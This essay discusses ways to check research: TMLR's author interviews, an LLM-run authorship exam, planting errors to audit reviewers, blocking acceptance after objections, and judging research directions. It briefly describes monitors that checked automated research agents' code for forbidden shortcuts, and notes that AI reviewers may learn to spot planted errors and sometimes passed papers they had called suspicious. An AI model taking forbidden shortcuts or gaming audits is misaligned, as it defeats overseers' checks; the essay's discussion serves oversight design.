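An editor can also test whether the people who signed a paper understand it. Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, tried this in August 2026. He informally picked ten submissions that were due for rejection without review and invited the authors to discuss them. TMLR published his account in September, under the title *Asking Authors About Their Own Papers*. 机器之心 gives the outcomes:

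| What happened | Papers |
|---|---|
| The author withdrew the paper | 1 |
| The author said they were too busy | 1 |
| The author didn't turn up | 1 |
| The author couldn't answer basic questions | 3 |
| The author could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| The author answered everything | 1 |

The basic questions were about things like what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol meant. One author couldn't find where the paper supported several key results stated in its abstract. In two cases, authors who had failed basic questions later emailed written answers. Pangram labelled both emails as 100% AI, so a questionnaire by email would probably have been useless.

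TMLR rejected all ten papers, including the one whose author had answered every question. Shah had found a major error in one of that paper's main conclusions. Understanding a paper evidently doesn't make it correct, but this author was able to recognise the error and admitted it, and TMLR allowed a corrected version.

The ten papers were a small sample of submissions that already looked bad, so we can't use them to estimate how many authors in general don't understand their own work. They do suggest that TMLR's editors were rejecting the right papers, which matters because TMLR now rejects about 53% of submissions without review, up from about 6% in 2023.

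Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight of the papers, or about three hours each, and no journal could spend that long on every submission. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), including Shah, tested a quicker version. A language model reads the paper and the author's description of what they contributed, writes questions and marks the answers. Thirty-one researchers each took two supervised exams, one on a paper of their own and one on an unfamiliar paper. Each exam had eight questions and a 15-minute limit.

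People averaged 49.7 out of 100 on exams about their own papers and 27.2 on exams about unfamiliar ones. If one exam of each kind were picked at random, the own-paper exam would have the higher score about 90% of the time. This rose to 93% without the multiple-choice questions, which people could answer by searching the document. Scores on unfamiliar papers didn't differ significantly between people who worked in the paper's field and those who didn't, so the exam seems to measure more than general expertise.

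The exam was much less reliable for individuals. Payan and colleagues say that, at best, it misjudges around 20% of real authors as non-authors, and they blame this mainly on rigid marking. One participant protested, "I made this up myself", after their answer about their own invention didn't match the marking scheme. Another scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper after five minutes' preparation, almost as much as the 53.1 they scored on their own paper.

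With a 20% error rate, the exam's reliability depends heavily on who takes it. Suppose a journal examines 1,000 authors, 100 of whom don't understand their papers, and the exam catches all 100. It would also flag 180 of the other 900, so only 36% of its flags would be right. If the journal instead examined 1,000 authors it already suspected, and half of them didn't understand their papers, 83% of its flags would be right. From January 2027, TMLR will require an automated interview based on this system for a subset of papers before they can go to full review. That policy is closer to the second case.

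A dishonest author could pass by studying the paper. The experiment hardly tested this, because participants had little reason to learn an unfamiliar paper well. One participant asked an AI to explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored only 1.3, but someone whose career depended on passing might study for a week. Studying would be some improvement, since the author could then at least answer for the paper. Payan and colleagues also point out that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate evidence.

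A company could similarly interview employees who approve AI-written code or research. The interview would show whether they understood what they had approved, but not whether the work was correct.

### Testing the reviewers

A journal or company can measure its own miss rate by regularly planting known errors in the work it sends to reviewers. If a checker has a true miss rate *p*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent planted errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

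*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A checker that catches all of 60 planted errors therefore has a miss rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Smaller tests, or tests with a few misses, are less informative:

| Errors planted | Errors missed | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

Planting papers would add very little reviewing work at a large conference. Sixty planted papers with four reviews each would have added 240 reviews to the 76,139 that ICLR's reviewers wrote for 2026, or 0.3%. The result would describe the reviewers as a group, since few of them would see more than one planted paper. Organisers would also need to include papers they believe are sound, to measure the false alarm rate.

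An audit could also separate careless readers from people who never opened the paper. A conference accepted Navin Kabra's paper even though its introduction warned that the text was gibberish. If organisers put an equally obvious warning in a few test papers, any reviewer who fails to mention it almost certainly hasn't read the paper. But a reviewer who gave the paper to a chatbot might pass.

Reviewers should know that the organisers plant errors, even if they don't know where. Some will then read everything more carefully. A single audit will therefore overstate how well reviewers normally perform, but if the audits continue, the extra care becomes normal practice.

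The result applies only to the kinds of error that were planted. A reviewer who finds 60 wrong calculations may still overlook an experiment that measures the wrong thing, and an AI reviewer may learn to recognise the style of the planted errors. Varying the errors helps, but nobody can plant an error they don't recognise as one. A good audit score therefore can't rule out the unrecognised errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues in AI safety research, where both people and AI agents could find a flawed result compelling.

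### Objections that block acceptance

Planted errors measure whether reviewers notice faults, but noticing a fault doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Several journals accepted John Bohannon's paper despite a scientific objection, and some AI reviewers gave passing scores to papers they had just called suspicious. A simple remedy is to block acceptance after a serious objection until someone other than the author confirms that the author has answered it. Independent confirmation is necessary because Bohannon responded to objections by adding more lichen photographs and left the fatal faults in place.

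Software can enforce such a rule. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, one monitor checked each agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. If either found a problem, the scoring program would not score the method. Approval covered only the version checked, so an agent that edited its code needed approval again. Journal editors under pressure to fill an issue are not restricted in a comparable way.

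The rule could have stopped at most 16 of the 157 acceptances in Bohannon's sting, because nobody at the other 141 journals had raised a scientific objection. It would probably matter more in a company where reviewers read the work carefully but managers want to release a product.

Giving every reviewer a veto would also block some sound papers. If four reviewers each wrongly raise a serious objection to 5% of sound papers, and their errors are independent, 19% of sound papers will face at least one. So the veto should apply only when a reviewer names a particular claim and describes what would settle the matter. "The untreated cells received no radiation" meets that standard, because the author can show that they did or repeat the experiment. An editor should remain free to overrule objections that don't meet it, such as "The topic is unimportant."

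*Position* (2025), a paper about machine-learning conferences, argues that reforming review probably can't keep out most bad papers, because reviewers have too little incentive to do better. It proposes a conference track for refutations and critiques of earlier papers, which would give critics some credit for their work. A blocking rule has the same incentive problem, since reviewers would have to do more and get nothing in return. But a published refutation comes after acceptance, which may be too late if an AI model was released because of the paper. A conference could have both a blocking rule and a refutation track, and publish any objection that the author never answered.

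### Work that has no such check

The value of a research direction depends on what the research would discover and how much that would matter. Nobody can check this with a lookup, a rerun or a proof, and it may take years to find out.

When a goal is measurable, judging research directions in advance matters less, because people can try them. The team behind the automated researchers also compared 30 runs in which agents started from an experienced researcher's idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. A poor idea wasted about half an hour of training and was soon evident from its score. Agents could therefore reduce ten measurable failures without anyone judging which of their 1,601 methods sounded best.

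The models in *TASTE* had to choose between research proposals with no score to learn from, and the best of them agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time. Success at a task with a score is therefore poor evidence that a model can choose well between proposals. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also points out that some failures have no tests because they are new, or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to write one. Agents that rely on test scores have nothing to work towards in those cases.

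Even when agents had a measurable goal, the improvement from working towards a single test didn't carry over to other tests of the same problem, so the team used three to five. For a broad goal such as making AI safe, somebody also has to decide what to test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research includes many tasks with no clear criterion for success.

Funders and managers can still check part of the decision by asking a team to write down, before it starts, what result within a year would show that the direction was failing. At the end of the year, they can compare the actual result with what the team wrote down, however persuasive its report is. This tests whether the research went as the team expected, but people still have to judge whether it was worth doing.
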